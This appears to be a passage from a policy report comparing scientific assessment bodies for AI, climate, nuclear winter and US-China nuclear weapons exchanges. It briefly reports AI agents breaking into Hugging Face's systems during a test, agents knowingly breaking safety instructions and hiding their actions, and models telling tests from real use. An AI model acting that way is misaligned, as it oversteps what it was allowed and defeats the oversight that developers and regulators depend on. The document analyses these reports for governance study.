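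Bengio and colleagues limited the second edition to "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable systems, and left out subjects the first had covered, such as bias and copyright. They found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a developer may fail to notice a dangerous ability before release. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This brings biosecurity into an AI assessment on causal grounds. Substantive linkage requires this kind of connection, but governments would still have to accept it.

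### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, without a vote. Under the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They produce an annual summary of existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and can add shorter briefs when they see a need. The resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI, which keeps it away from the most sensitive disputes between states but also prevents it from assessing how AI might affect the control of nuclear weapons.

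Anyone could apply to the UN's AI panel through an open call. More than 2,600 people did, and three UN bodies reviewed them, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres then recommended 40 people, with no more than two from any country or employer, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* says that the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly voted 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and China in favour (Desmarais, 2026).

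The American delegate said that her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, she also complained that the panel's selection had not been transparent. The panel nevertheless has two members from the United States, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, and two from China, Haitao Song and Jian Wang. As at Pugwash, scientists can take part even when their government disapproves. But the Soviet scientists at Pugwash reported back to leaders who wanted to hear from them, and it is not clear that anyone in the White House is interested in what the American members have to say.

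The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before governments gathered in Geneva for a new annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's members had full discretion over the report's content. They describe it as their "broad consensus" and do not expect every member to endorse every point (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave prominent space to warnings from the two co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

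Bengio has a role in both bodies, so he is an obvious person to carry ideas between them. Two of the UN panel's other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are also senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. Both publications describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for clear evidence about AI may act too late. Such agreement is not independent confirmation, since some of the same people helped to produce both texts.

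### What the designers kept and what they dropped

| | IPCC | *International AI Safety Report* | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate science, impacts and responses | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Governments' part in choosing experts | Elect the leaders and nominate authors | Nominate advisers who comment on drafts | Appoint members from the Secretary-General's list |
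| Final say over the summary | Governments, line by line | The writers and their chair | The panel |
| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | About a year | A year, with briefs in between |

Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) finds that the panel's design draws on lessons from other UN processes, including climate science. Some details of the resolution support this. It calls for work that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, a formula long associated with the IPCC. It also requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, as the IPCC has done for its working groups since 1993. Similar wording would be weak evidence on its own, but there is also testimony from a negotiator.

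Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's talks on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he places the UN's AI panel in the same line of institutions as the IPCC and IPBES and describes a dispute over how closely it should follow their model. The developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence and largely prevailed.

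In 1987 the United States was the government that asked for official control of a scientific assessment. Companies and universities in a few rich countries, and now China, dominate AI research much as Western scientists dominated climate research, so developing countries had similar worries in both periods. For AI, their delegates did not get a plenary like the one in which smaller states can hold the IPCC to account. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had suggested, as a compromise, that a separate advisory council could review the annual report to give it political legitimacy, but the resolution does not include this step.

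The resolution also doesn't specify how the panel should make decisions or review drafts. In the IPCC and IPBES, governments settle such rules in plenary. Oweke writes that the AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to both write and apply the rules, with members who meet mostly online and seldom know the UN well. In some respects the panel is closer to the six-member group of 1986 than to the IPCC. It is small, independent and reliant on outside funding, since the resolution provides only for support from existing UN resources and voluntary donations. Unlike that group, it has a mandate from the General Assembly and regular occasions to address governments.

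### Evidence that changes within months

The strongest reason for dropping the IPCC's procedure is how quickly AI changes. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows between three and eight times between annual reports. Over a six-year IPCC cycle it would grow more than a thousandfold, if the trend lasted. An account of what AI can do describes systems that hardly anyone uses six years later. Climate scientists also revise their findings, but their estimates of how much carbon dioxide warms the planet are still useful after that long.

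The UN panel publishes briefs because even annual reports struggle to keep up with AI. The first, published on 21 September 2026, covers an incident in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test at OpenAI. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates the incident to between May and July. In a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the panel said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. More seriously, it said that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

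The brief drew criticism within weeks. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the system did what its developers built it to do and that the panel shifted blame from the company to the model. They would rather hold firms liable than look for technical fixes. They also reject the panel's use of the agents' written reasoning as a sign of motive, because they think such text only reflects what is plausible given the training data and the prompt.

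Part of this criticism is overstated, since the panel did name poor security as the immediate lesson and discussed liability. The company's responsibility also doesn't rule out a problem with how it trained the model. Still, the critics and the panel disagree about what caused the incident and whether an agent's written reasoning is good evidence, so they don't share the causal beliefs or the tests of validity that Haas's definition requires. Karen Litfin's point about ozone also applies. By choosing this incident and describing it as a loss of control, the panel influenced which policies would seem reasonable, even though its mandate forbids it to prescribe any.

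The briefs' speed also has a drawback. Oweke notes that they undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and the panel released this one in an "advance unedited" form. An IPCC chapter goes through two rounds of review, partly because a small group of authors may share a blind spot. The ozone panels offer a useful middle way, since they answer governments' specific questions between their main reports but follow a settled process. The AI panel could do the same with little effort by publishing its rules for briefs and inviting outside comments on each draft.

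Access to evidence is harder to fix. The IPCC can work by summarising published research because public bodies and universities make most of the important measurements. The resolution gives the AI panel the same task of analysing existing research, but the most informative results in AI often come from tests that companies run on their own models, sometimes before release, and companies choose what to publish. The resolution gives the panel no power to request unpublished data. The panel's members write that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models and depend on systems they cannot inspect.

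Experts from industry could fill some of this gap, as they did for ozone, and four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. The comparison with ozone is only partly reassuring, because many of the engineers on the ozone technology panel worked for users of CFCs, while the AI panel's industry members are closer to the position of CFC producers, who had a more direct interest in the findings. These members must disclose their interests and serve as individuals, which is reasonable protection against bias in the panel's reports but does not ensure that the reports include unpublished test results.

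It is not clear that the AI panel should have given governments more control. The usual argument for doing so is that states accept findings they have helped to approve, and Ripert's recollections support it for the early 1990s. But the United States has since left the IPCC, even though it could object to every line of a summary there. It also opposed the AI panel, which gave governments no such power. A vote on the text would probably not have won over an administration that distrusts international bodies in general. It might have mattered more to the developing countries that asked for a role and did not get one.

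After a meeting of experts, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that no single institution could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks, because including more countries and subjects makes an assessment slower and less focused. The current division of labour fits this conclusion fairly well. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their report partly to complement the UN panel, which covers subjects from education to human rights and draws members from every region. The narrower report can examine extreme risks in more depth, while the UN panel can address all governments with more legitimacy.

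Neither body is backed by a treaty that obliges governments to reconsider their controls in light of the science, which is what made the ozone assessments so effective. The UN panel presents its work at the Global Dialogue, which produces a non-binding summary by its co-chairs. The Dialogue will go somewhat beyond discussion in 2027, when governments are due to consult on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The panel's next annual report should be ready for that meeting in May, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. If delegates use its findings in their arguments, the panel will have begun to do for AI what the IPCC did for the negotiators of the climate convention. The General Assembly may decide, in its review of the UN's digital policies, whether the panel continues in its present form.

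## Nuclear winter: atmospheric scientists in nuclear policy

Nuclear winter is the cold and darkness that could follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight over much of the Earth. The scientists who raised the possibility in the early 1980s had mostly studied ozone, volcanic dust and the atmospheres of other planets. Whereas Pugwash moved from nuclear to biological weapons by keeping its format and bringing in new experts, these atmospheric scientists took their own models into nuclear policy, where few of them had any standing.

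### From fires to failed harvests

The heat of a nuclear explosion can set fire to buildings and fuel stores over a wide area. If the fires are intense and the wind is light, they may merge into a firestorm, in which air rushes in from all sides and a column of hot air carries smoke upwards. Smoke from cities contains a lot of soot, which absorbs sunlight. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but almost none falls in the stratosphere, so soot that gets there can stay for years. Sunlight also heats the soot, which makes it rise higher. The ground beneath cools, rainfall declines, and crops fail even in countries far from the fighting.

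The amount of smoke matters a great deal because smoke dims sunlight exponentially. With the sun overhead, the share of sunlight that gets through is roughly e^(−*kM*), where *M* is the mass of smoke above each square metre of ground and *k* is the area over which each gram absorbs light. If 200 million tonnes of smoke spread over the middle half of the Northern Hemisphere, there would be about 1.6 grams above each square metre. If *k* is 3 square metres per gram, less than 1% of the light would get through. Half as much smoke would let through about 9%, and a tenth as much would let through more than 60%.

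Nobody can measure beforehand how much smoke a nuclear war would produce. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review of the research written for a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, found large uncertainties in most steps of the prediction, including how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise.

### The 1983 study

In 1975 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that a nuclear war might raise as much dust and smoke as a large volcanic eruption, and that the effect would probably stay within the climate's normal range. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022), Paul Crutzen worried that the panel had not fully accounted for the smoke from firestorms.

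Crutzen was known for showing that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone, and the Swedish journal *Ambio* had asked him to write about what a nuclear war would do to the ozone layer. He had recently collected smoke from burning forests in Brazil, so he and the American chemist John Birks decided to consider fires as well. In 1982 they supposed that a war might burn a million square kilometres of forest, and estimated that the smoke would cut noon sunlight by at least half and perhaps by more than 99%. *Physics Today* reported in 1985 that they were the first to quantify this effect. They did not calculate how far temperatures would fall.

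Richard Turco and four colleagues studied how smoke from a nuclear war would affect the climate. Turco had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for years and had modelled the dust from the asteroid impact that may have killed the dinosaurs. James Pollack and Brian Toon had studied a dust storm that cooled Mars and then, with Carl Sagan, volcanic eruptions. Sagan (1983) wrote in *Nuclear Winter*, an article in the magazine *Parade*, that the group had checked its volcano calculations against real temperature records and found good agreement. But those eruptions had usually cooled the Earth by only a fraction of a degree, so the check was weak evidence that the calculations would hold for much thicker smoke.

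Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) simulated wars of 100 to 10,000 megatons in a paper that became known as TTAPS, after its authors' initials. Their one-dimensional climate model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and calculated the temperature at each height from the sunlight and heat passing through. It had no winds or seasons and could not represent heat flowing from the oceans to the land.

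In the main scenario, more than 10,000 explosions with a total yield of 5,000 megatons put over 200 million tonnes of smoke into the air. Land temperatures fell to about −20°C within a month and stayed below normal for around 300 days. A 100-megaton attack on cities also caused severe cooling, because cities contain so much flammable material.

Sagan reasoned from the smaller attack that if even a fraction of the existing weapons could cause a climatic catastrophe, there might be a number of warheads below which one could not happen. He put this threshold between 500 and 2,000 warheads worldwide, when the two superpowers owned more than 50,000. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) therefore called for reducing strategic arsenals to a small percentage of their existing size.

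Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, reached similar results that year. The National Security Archive (2024) published their internal study, which estimated that a full-scale war could cool continents by up to 30°C. Livermore had no obvious reason to exaggerate. But every group relied on the same scant evidence about how much smoke a burning city produces, so their agreement was stronger evidence for the climate physics than for the size of the threat.

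### The link with Moscow

In the Soviet Union, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov of the Academy of Sciences' Computing Centre simulated the effects of a nuclear war with a three-dimensional global model that included winds. They too found that continents could cool by several tens of degrees for months. The model had a very coarse grid and used annual average sunlight instead of seasons. It was adapted from an American model, and Aleksandrov had learned to work with such models in 1978 at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado.

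In April 1983 a large group of scientists reviewed the TTAPS results at a closed meeting in Massachusetts. A public conference followed in Washington on 31 October and 1 November. Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy, and several colleagues joined by satellite from Moscow and endorsed the main findings in front of the American audience. The next year Aleksandrov, Stenchikov and scientists from NCAR published a joint paper in *Ambio* comparing their models.

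The Soviet and American models gave similar results, but one was derived from the other, so their agreement is weaker evidence of independent confirmation. In a harsher 1985 assessment, which Scouras and colleagues quote, the US Department of Defense accused the Soviets of choosing to "mirror back to us our own technical analysis" and of exploiting the subject for propaganda. Aleksandrov could not answer because he had disappeared during a visit to Madrid that March, and nobody has established what happened to him.

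The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), part of the International Council of Scientific Unions, conducted the broadest review. About 300 scientists from some 30 countries, including both superpowers, took part. They published one volume on the atmosphere and another on ecosystems and farming in 1985 and 1986. They concluded that hunger could kill more people than the explosions, and that many of the dead would be in countries that had stayed out of the war.

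This conclusion did not depend on freezing temperatures. Rice can fail if the growing season is only a few degrees cooler, and many countries would also lose imported food, fertiliser and fuel. SCOPE's result was therefore less sensitive than the TTAPS temperatures to errors in the estimated amount of smoke. SCOPE was reviewing both nuclear winter and greenhouse warming, and it prepared the assessment of warming that scientists discussed at Villach in October 1985.

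### Nuclear fall

Thompson and Schneider helped to confirm the original finding and later became its best-known critics. *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war* (Covey, Schneider and Thompson, 1984) used NCAR's three-dimensional model and found that temperatures in continental interiors could drop well below freezing within days in any season. Two years later, *Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986) reported much milder results from an improved model.

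In the new model, rain removed smoke as it spread, and heat from the oceans warmed the land. In summer, land in the northern mid-latitudes cooled by roughly 10 to 15°C on average, compared with about 35°C in the main TTAPS scenario. Winter cooling was smaller still. Schneider called this a nuclear "fall". He and Thompson considered human extinction extremely unlikely and saw no sharp threshold of the kind Sagan had proposed, but they still expected cooling on this scale to ruin harvests. Supporters of TTAPS replied that TTAPS had warned that the oceans would soften the cooling, and that the gap between the results was smaller in a like-for-like comparison.

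Thompson and Schneider changed their position when the evidence changed, as Haas would expect of an epistemic community, and their new result weakened their earlier paper. The TTAPS group also lowered its estimates in 1990, to an average cooling of 10 to 20°C over land beneath the smoke. These researchers shared a causal theory and standards of evidence, but not a policy aim. Sagan wanted both sides to cut their arsenals below a threshold that Thompson and Schneider did not think existed. By Haas's definition, the researchers were closer to a scientific discipline than to an epistemic community.

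Other critics accused Sagan and his allies of putting politics before science. *Nuclear Winter* (1985), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, pointed out that Sagan's *Parade* article appeared almost two months before *Science* published TTAPS. The physicist Seitz declared the theory dead in *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (1986), published in the *Wall Street Journal*. The climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* that the subject had "become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity", a remark repeated in a critic's blog post, *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016).

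The complaint about publicity is partly fair. The closed meeting in April had given other scientists a chance to object, but the public heard the most frightening version before specialists could read the full paper. The American Institute of Physics writes that the authors announced their results explicitly to promote arms control. It adds that most of the critics opposed nuclear disarmament, so politics also affected who looked for errors.

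Governments were just as selective. Soviet officials treated nuclear winter as proven and used it to argue that the United States should accept their arms control proposals. The political scientist Leon Gouré told Congress in 1984 that he saw no public sign that it had affected Soviet strategy or civil defence. President Reagan cited nuclear winter in support of his planned missile defence system, the Strategic Defense Initiative. The Department of Defense concluded that nuclear winter strengthened the case for its existing policy of deterrence.

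### What later models found

Interest collapsed after the Cold War. Research resumed in 2007, when Alan Robock, Toon and others used modern climate models to study a war between India and Pakistan. They found that such a war could cool the planet by an average of 1.25°C for several years and reduce rainfall by about 10%. For a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, they found global cooling of 7 to 8°C and 45% less rain and snow. In 2019 the group repeated the US-Russia simulation with a different climate model and got consistent results.

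These figures are averages over land and sea, so they look smaller than those from the 1980s, which described a severe cold spell over land that lasted for months. In the newer models, the cooling lasts for years. These models extend higher into the atmosphere, where heated soot can stay above the rain.

In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, simulated the same war between India and Pakistan with the same climate model that Robock's colleagues had used, and found no nuclear winter. In its simulation of the fires, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Robock and two colleagues replied that the simulated fire was unlike one in a crowded South Asian city, because there was too little to burn and no firestorm developed. In 2020 researchers at Livermore got a result in between, with more cooling than Los Alamos had found but a quicker recovery than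 in the earlier work.

The dispute is therefore mostly about how cities would burn. The historical evidence is inconclusive, since a firestorm burned Hiroshima in 1945 but none formed at Nagasaki. Researchers would need surveys of what cities contain and better simulations of urban fires to resolve the dispute, and climate scientists don't usually do either kind of work.

In the 1980s, American government agencies paid for most research on nuclear winter. Later funders included the Swiss foreign ministry, Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons and Open Philanthropy, a private American grant-maker. Scouras and colleagues take this shift as a sign that governments had lost interest.

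### Did it help to end the arms race?

Some of the scientists who studied nuclear winter believe the research influenced nuclear policy. Robock, of Rutgers University, and colleagues titled a 2023 article *How nuclear winter has saved the world, so far*. Mikhail Gorbachev's own account supports this view. He told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard in 2000 that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. Reagan also took the idea seriously enough to discuss it in a 1985 interview, in which he recalled a volcanic eruption that had once brought snow in July. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he considered nuclear winter "theoretically possible".

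However, Gorbachev spoke many years later, and scientific evidence is a flattering reason for a leader to give. No internal document from the time has yet shown that he changed a negotiating position because of the models. In December 1984, shortly before he took power, American intelligence agencies admitted in the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* that they did not know what Soviet leaders privately believed about nuclear winter. In April 1982, more than a year before TTAPS, Reagan had already said that nobody could win a nuclear war.

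The treaties also do not look like a response to Sagan's argument. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles removed a class of weapons but only a small part of the two arsenals. The strategic arms treaty of 1991 allowed each side about 6,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers, far above the threshold. Neither treaty stopped the two countries from aiming at cities, although burning cities would produce most of the smoke.

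Other explanations fit the timing better. Gorbachev needed to reduce military spending and wanted better relations with the West. Both leaders disliked nuclear weapons, and the Chernobyl accident in 1986 showed Soviet officials how hard it was to cope with even one damaged reactor. The Soviet government also became willing to accept inspectors, which removed an obstacle that had blocked agreement since the 1960s. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that the idea of nuclear winter had a significant effect on the arms cuts. The idea probably added to both leaders' existing fear of nuclear war.

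The effect on military planning was modest too. In 1985, consultants warned the Pentagon that moving people from cities to the countryside might not improve their long-term chances of survival, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. The consultants' report did not represent official policy.

Scientists from the two blocs did cooperate more, at least for a time. They shared models, wrote together and took part in SCOPE. Congress required the United States to hold talks with the Soviet Union about joint studies of nuclear war's effects. In 1986 Velikhov arranged for American seismologists to set up instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site, an idea similar to Pugwash's "black boxes". Velikhov had taken part in the satellite link, so one project may have led to the other through him. But he had many other American contacts, and the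 seismic project might well have happened without the nuclear winter research.

### The National Academies look again

In 2020 Congress ordered a new study of nuclear war's environmental effects, excluding radioactive fallout. The National Academies published the study as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* on 25 June 2025. The committee considered four scenarios, from a single detonation to large exchanges, and found major uncertainties and data gaps at every stage between the explosions and their effects. At the launch, its members urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

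The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, paid for the study. The committee had reasons to be cautious apart from its sponsor's interests, though some readers may suspect that those interests influenced it. The Los Alamos and Livermore results had already shown how much depends on the fires, and ignoring the disagreement would have made the committee less credible.

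The committee's main proposal was for American agencies to organise model comparisons, in which several teams simulate the same war and then look for why their results differ. Climate scientists have worked this way for decades, and UNEP used a similar exercise to settle an argument about ozone in 1987. Nuclear research could readily adopt the method, and doing so would not require anyone to agree about disarmament first.

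### The UN panel

The United Nations last studied the climatic effects of nuclear war in 1988. In 2023 scientific advisers to the treaty banning nuclear weapons proposed a new study, according to IPS's *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons* (2025). Ireland and New Zealand took the idea to the General Assembly, which created the Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War in December 2024. The Assembly asked the panel to review research and allowed it to commission new studies, including modelling, whereas the IPCC and the UN's AI panel do not commission studies.

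The Secretary-General appointed 21 members in July 2025. UNODA's *Members of the independent scientific Panel on the effects of nuclear war*, from the UN's disarmament office, and a United Nations press release describe their careers. Sorted by their main work, though several could fit in more than one row, they are:

| Field | Members |
|---|---|
| Physics, radiation protection and nuclear weapons | 6 |
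| Atmosphere and climate | 4 |
| Oceans, water and environmental chemistry | 3 |
| Agriculture, food and animal health | 3 |
| Medicine and public health | 3 |
| Politics and economics | 2 |

Several panel members have ties to earlier cooperation. Stenchikov, one of the panel's four atmospheric scientists, ran the Soviet simulations in 1983. Laura Revell also serves on the Montreal Protocol's panel on environmental effects. Andrew Haines contributed to the IPCC three times and belonged to the council of an international physicians' movement against nuclear war. The chair, the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, sat on the executive committee of Pugwash. Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos wrote his doctoral thesis on ozone chemistry and studies how wildfire smoke cools the climate. Zhao Wuwen comes from the academy that develops China's nuclear weapons.

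Few bodies have as many members with experience of other global risks as this panel. It also has members from an American and a Chinese weapons laboratory, which will make it harder for the panel to overlook technical objections from the weapons establishment. But these members serve in a personal capacity, and their presence does not commit either government to the findings.

The panel first met in September 2025 and planned to meet every three months, with seven working groups. In April 2026 it consulted governments and campaigners during the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). Pugwash held a workshop in Stockholm that June and published papers from it in November. In Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), the organisers say they want the new science to reach policymakers.

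The panel risks repeating Sagan's difficulty. Its deputy chair, Masao Tomonaga, is a physician who survived the bombing of Nagasaki. When the panel began work, he told reporters that he hoped to show through science that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race (Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*). His experience gives him good reason to oppose nuclear weapons, but even the severe results of recent models do not establish that humans would go extinct. Officials who want to dismiss the report could quote him. The panel could protect itself by publishing a range of estimates for each scenario and explaining the Los Alamos result as carefully as Robock's.

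The UN panel on the effects of nuclear war will also have to persuade governments that did not vote for it. The General Assembly approved the panel with 144 votes in favour, according to UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN. Britain, France and Russia voted against it. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* reports that the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea abstained, so China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour. The panel's report is due in autumn 2027.

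## Exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists

Until the late 1980s, the scientists who built China's nuclear weapons rarely discussed limiting such weapons with foreign colleagues. From 1988 an arms control committee of the US National Academies held private talks with them, and in the 1990s the American nuclear weapons laboratories began joint projects with their Chinese counterparts. Accusations of espionage ended the laboratory projects in 1999, but the academies' talks continued. Some of the same Chinese scientists took part in both, which makes it easier to see why only the talks survived.

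### The academies' talks

The academies' Committee on International Security and Arms Control already held private talks with Soviet scientists. Its chairman, the Stanford physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, wanted similar talks with China, where he was well known for advising the government on a particle accelerator. In *Controlled Exchanges*, Wang (2019) uses Panofsky's diary to reconstruct the first meeting, in Beijing on 23 May 1988. Panofsky brought one student to take notes and met about 30 Chinese scientists and analysts, including Yu Min, the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb. They asked who paid for his committee, and he said private foundations did. When they asked whether the American government followed its advice, he said he could not be certain. They also pointed out that China had no comparable independent body.

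Whether the talks continued depended on Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of the Chinese weapons programme, who had stayed away. The physicist T. D. Lee, who had gone to the United States with Zhu as a student in 1946, arranged for Panofsky and Zhu to have lunch the next day. Zhu promised to do his best, and a formal two-day meeting followed in October.

The October meeting covered weapons in space, limits on nuclear testing and deep cuts in the superpowers' arsenals. Hu Side, a leader of the institute that designed China's warheads, explained that a ban on tests above 10 kilotons would achieve little. Designers could still test the first stage of a hydrogen bomb, which is the hardest part to get right and usually explodes with a force below 10 kilotons.

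Hu recalled years later that China's Central Military Commission had to approve the talks. Every night the Chinese delegates reported to Zhu, who suggested what they should ask and what opinions they should express. This oversight counts against treating the two delegations as one epistemic community. But through the nightly reports, the Americans' arguments reached the head of the weapons programme within hours, much as Pugwash's arguments could reach the Kremlin through delegates the Kremlin had approved.

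The academies interrupted their exchanges after the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989. The talks resumed in California in October 1991. By then Zhu had set up the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control as a counterpart to Panofsky's committee, and he led its delegation. He told the meeting that people had exaggerated the military significance of nuclear weapons. The two sides agreed that the only purpose of such weapons should be to deter other states from using theirs, which was close to China's official policy but not to America's.

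### Did the talks change Chinese policy?

Panofsky thought the talks had changed China's position on one point. China wanted to keep the right to use nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation, although these are hard to distinguish from weapons tests. The Americans described how their own and the Soviet Union's attempts had failed, and China had dropped the demand by the time it signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. However, He Zuoxiu, a physicist who had resisted the Americans' argument in the talks, said he later changed his mind because of the pollution such explosions would cause. Wang thinks the talks may have influenced the government but cannot confirm it while the Chinese archives stay closed.

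Zhu and his colleagues also used their knowledge of arms control to improve China's weapons. In 1986, before the talks began, they persuaded the government to speed up underground testing because they expected the United States to propose a complete ban. They persuaded it to do so again in 1992. This helped China finish its new warheads before a ban. On 29 July 1996, hours after the last test in the series, China announced that it would stop testing.

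The talks' effect on Chinese expertise is better documented than their effect on any treaty. Zhu expanded the staff working on arms control, made arms control physics a branch of applied physics and began training students in it. This gave China specialists who had a professional interest in arms control and could explain it to the government.

### Laboratory visits and joint projects

The other channel grew out of visits between weapons scientists. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) gives the fullest account. Hecker is not a neutral source, since he directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and helped create the programme. The early go-between was Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai. In 1982 Yang arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to visit the Chinese test site at Lop Nur,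 where Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home rock samples.

Five more Americans visited in 1990. According to Hecker, the Chinese knew that only two of them were full weapons scientists and that the other three worked in foreign intelligence analysis. What such visitors learned about the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese tests more precisely, according to an article from the American Foreign Service Association. Both sides were therefore collecting information from the start, and neither could have been very surprised that the other was doing so.

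In October 1994 Hecker visited the China Academy of Engineering Physics in Mianyang, which develops China's nuclear weapons and which Hu Side now led. Hecker wanted to know how securely China stored its nuclear materials, a concern he had developed in Russia after the Soviet collapse. His hosts spoke openly about many subjects but did not mention that they were conducting a nuclear test at Lop Nur that week.

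Hecker recommended starting with basic science, where scientists build trust most easily, and then working towards the security of nuclear materials and the safety of warheads. The US State Department had approved cooperation in July but limited it to nonproliferation and safeguards. A group from six government bodies supervised every contact, and Los Alamos lost touch with many of the weapons researchers it had got to know.

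*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes what the laboratories did within these limits. Prindle managed the China programme at Sandia, one of the three American weapons laboratories along with Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. Workshops began in 1996. The largest project was a demonstration, held near Beijing in mid-1998, of how to stop thieves or disloyal staff from removing nuclear material. The Chinese provided a vault, the material and instruments to measure it. The Americans provided sensors, a computer that controlled entry and alarms, and software to account for the material.

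At a workshop on export controls in August 1997, the Americans explained how their laboratories help officials decide which technologies to restrict. Eighteen scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. One of the academy's representatives concluded that "the government has to listen to us" because its scientists knew which technologies were critical. Haas's theory predicts that experts will claim authority in this way, but the remark is not evidence that the government listened.

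The Chinese declined other proposals. The Americans suggested studying seismic signals from mining in both countries, so that analysts would be less likely to mistake a mine blast for a nuclear test. The Mianyang academy said the work was outside its scope. The institute that had run China's tests feared the data would let outsiders work out how powerful past explosions had been. By contrast, in 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union had each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site.

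### Why the United States helped Russia more

American and Russian weapons scientists began working together in 1992. They started with basic physics, as Hecker later proposed for China, and the trust they built helped them move on to securing nuclear materials across Russia's nuclear weapons complex. The American government paid for much of this work because it feared that a bankrupt Russia might lose control of its weapons. In the exchanges with China, each side paid its own costs.

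In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares such decisions to examine when a state will share nuclear safety and security technology with a rival. One of his examples is the permissive action link, an electronic lock that prevents anyone from setting off a weapon without a code. In the early 1960s, American officials could tell the Soviet Union about the principle of these locks without handing over a design, and Soviet engineers could then design their own.

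Complex safety systems are harder to share because they depend on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by working together and cannot fully write down. The experts have to spend time with each other, and one side may learn something that helps it build better weapons. Ding argues that governments are more willing to take this risk if their scientists already trust each other. American and Russian scientists had built such trust by the mid-1990s, and the United States helped Russia secure its arsenal. American and Chinese scientists had much weaker ties, and the United States withheld similar help from China.

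Hecker's history fits this argument in part. He too thought that work on warhead safety would have to wait until other projects had built trust. But his history also suggests that limited contact was partly a cause of low trust, because Washington restricted exchanges that might have built it. Officials were concerned not only about tacit knowledge but also about Chinese espionage and China's links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. China also had more to gain from close contact than the United States did. It had conducted about 45 nuclear tests, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union and 1,054 by the United States, so American scientists could not expect to learn as much from China as from Russia.

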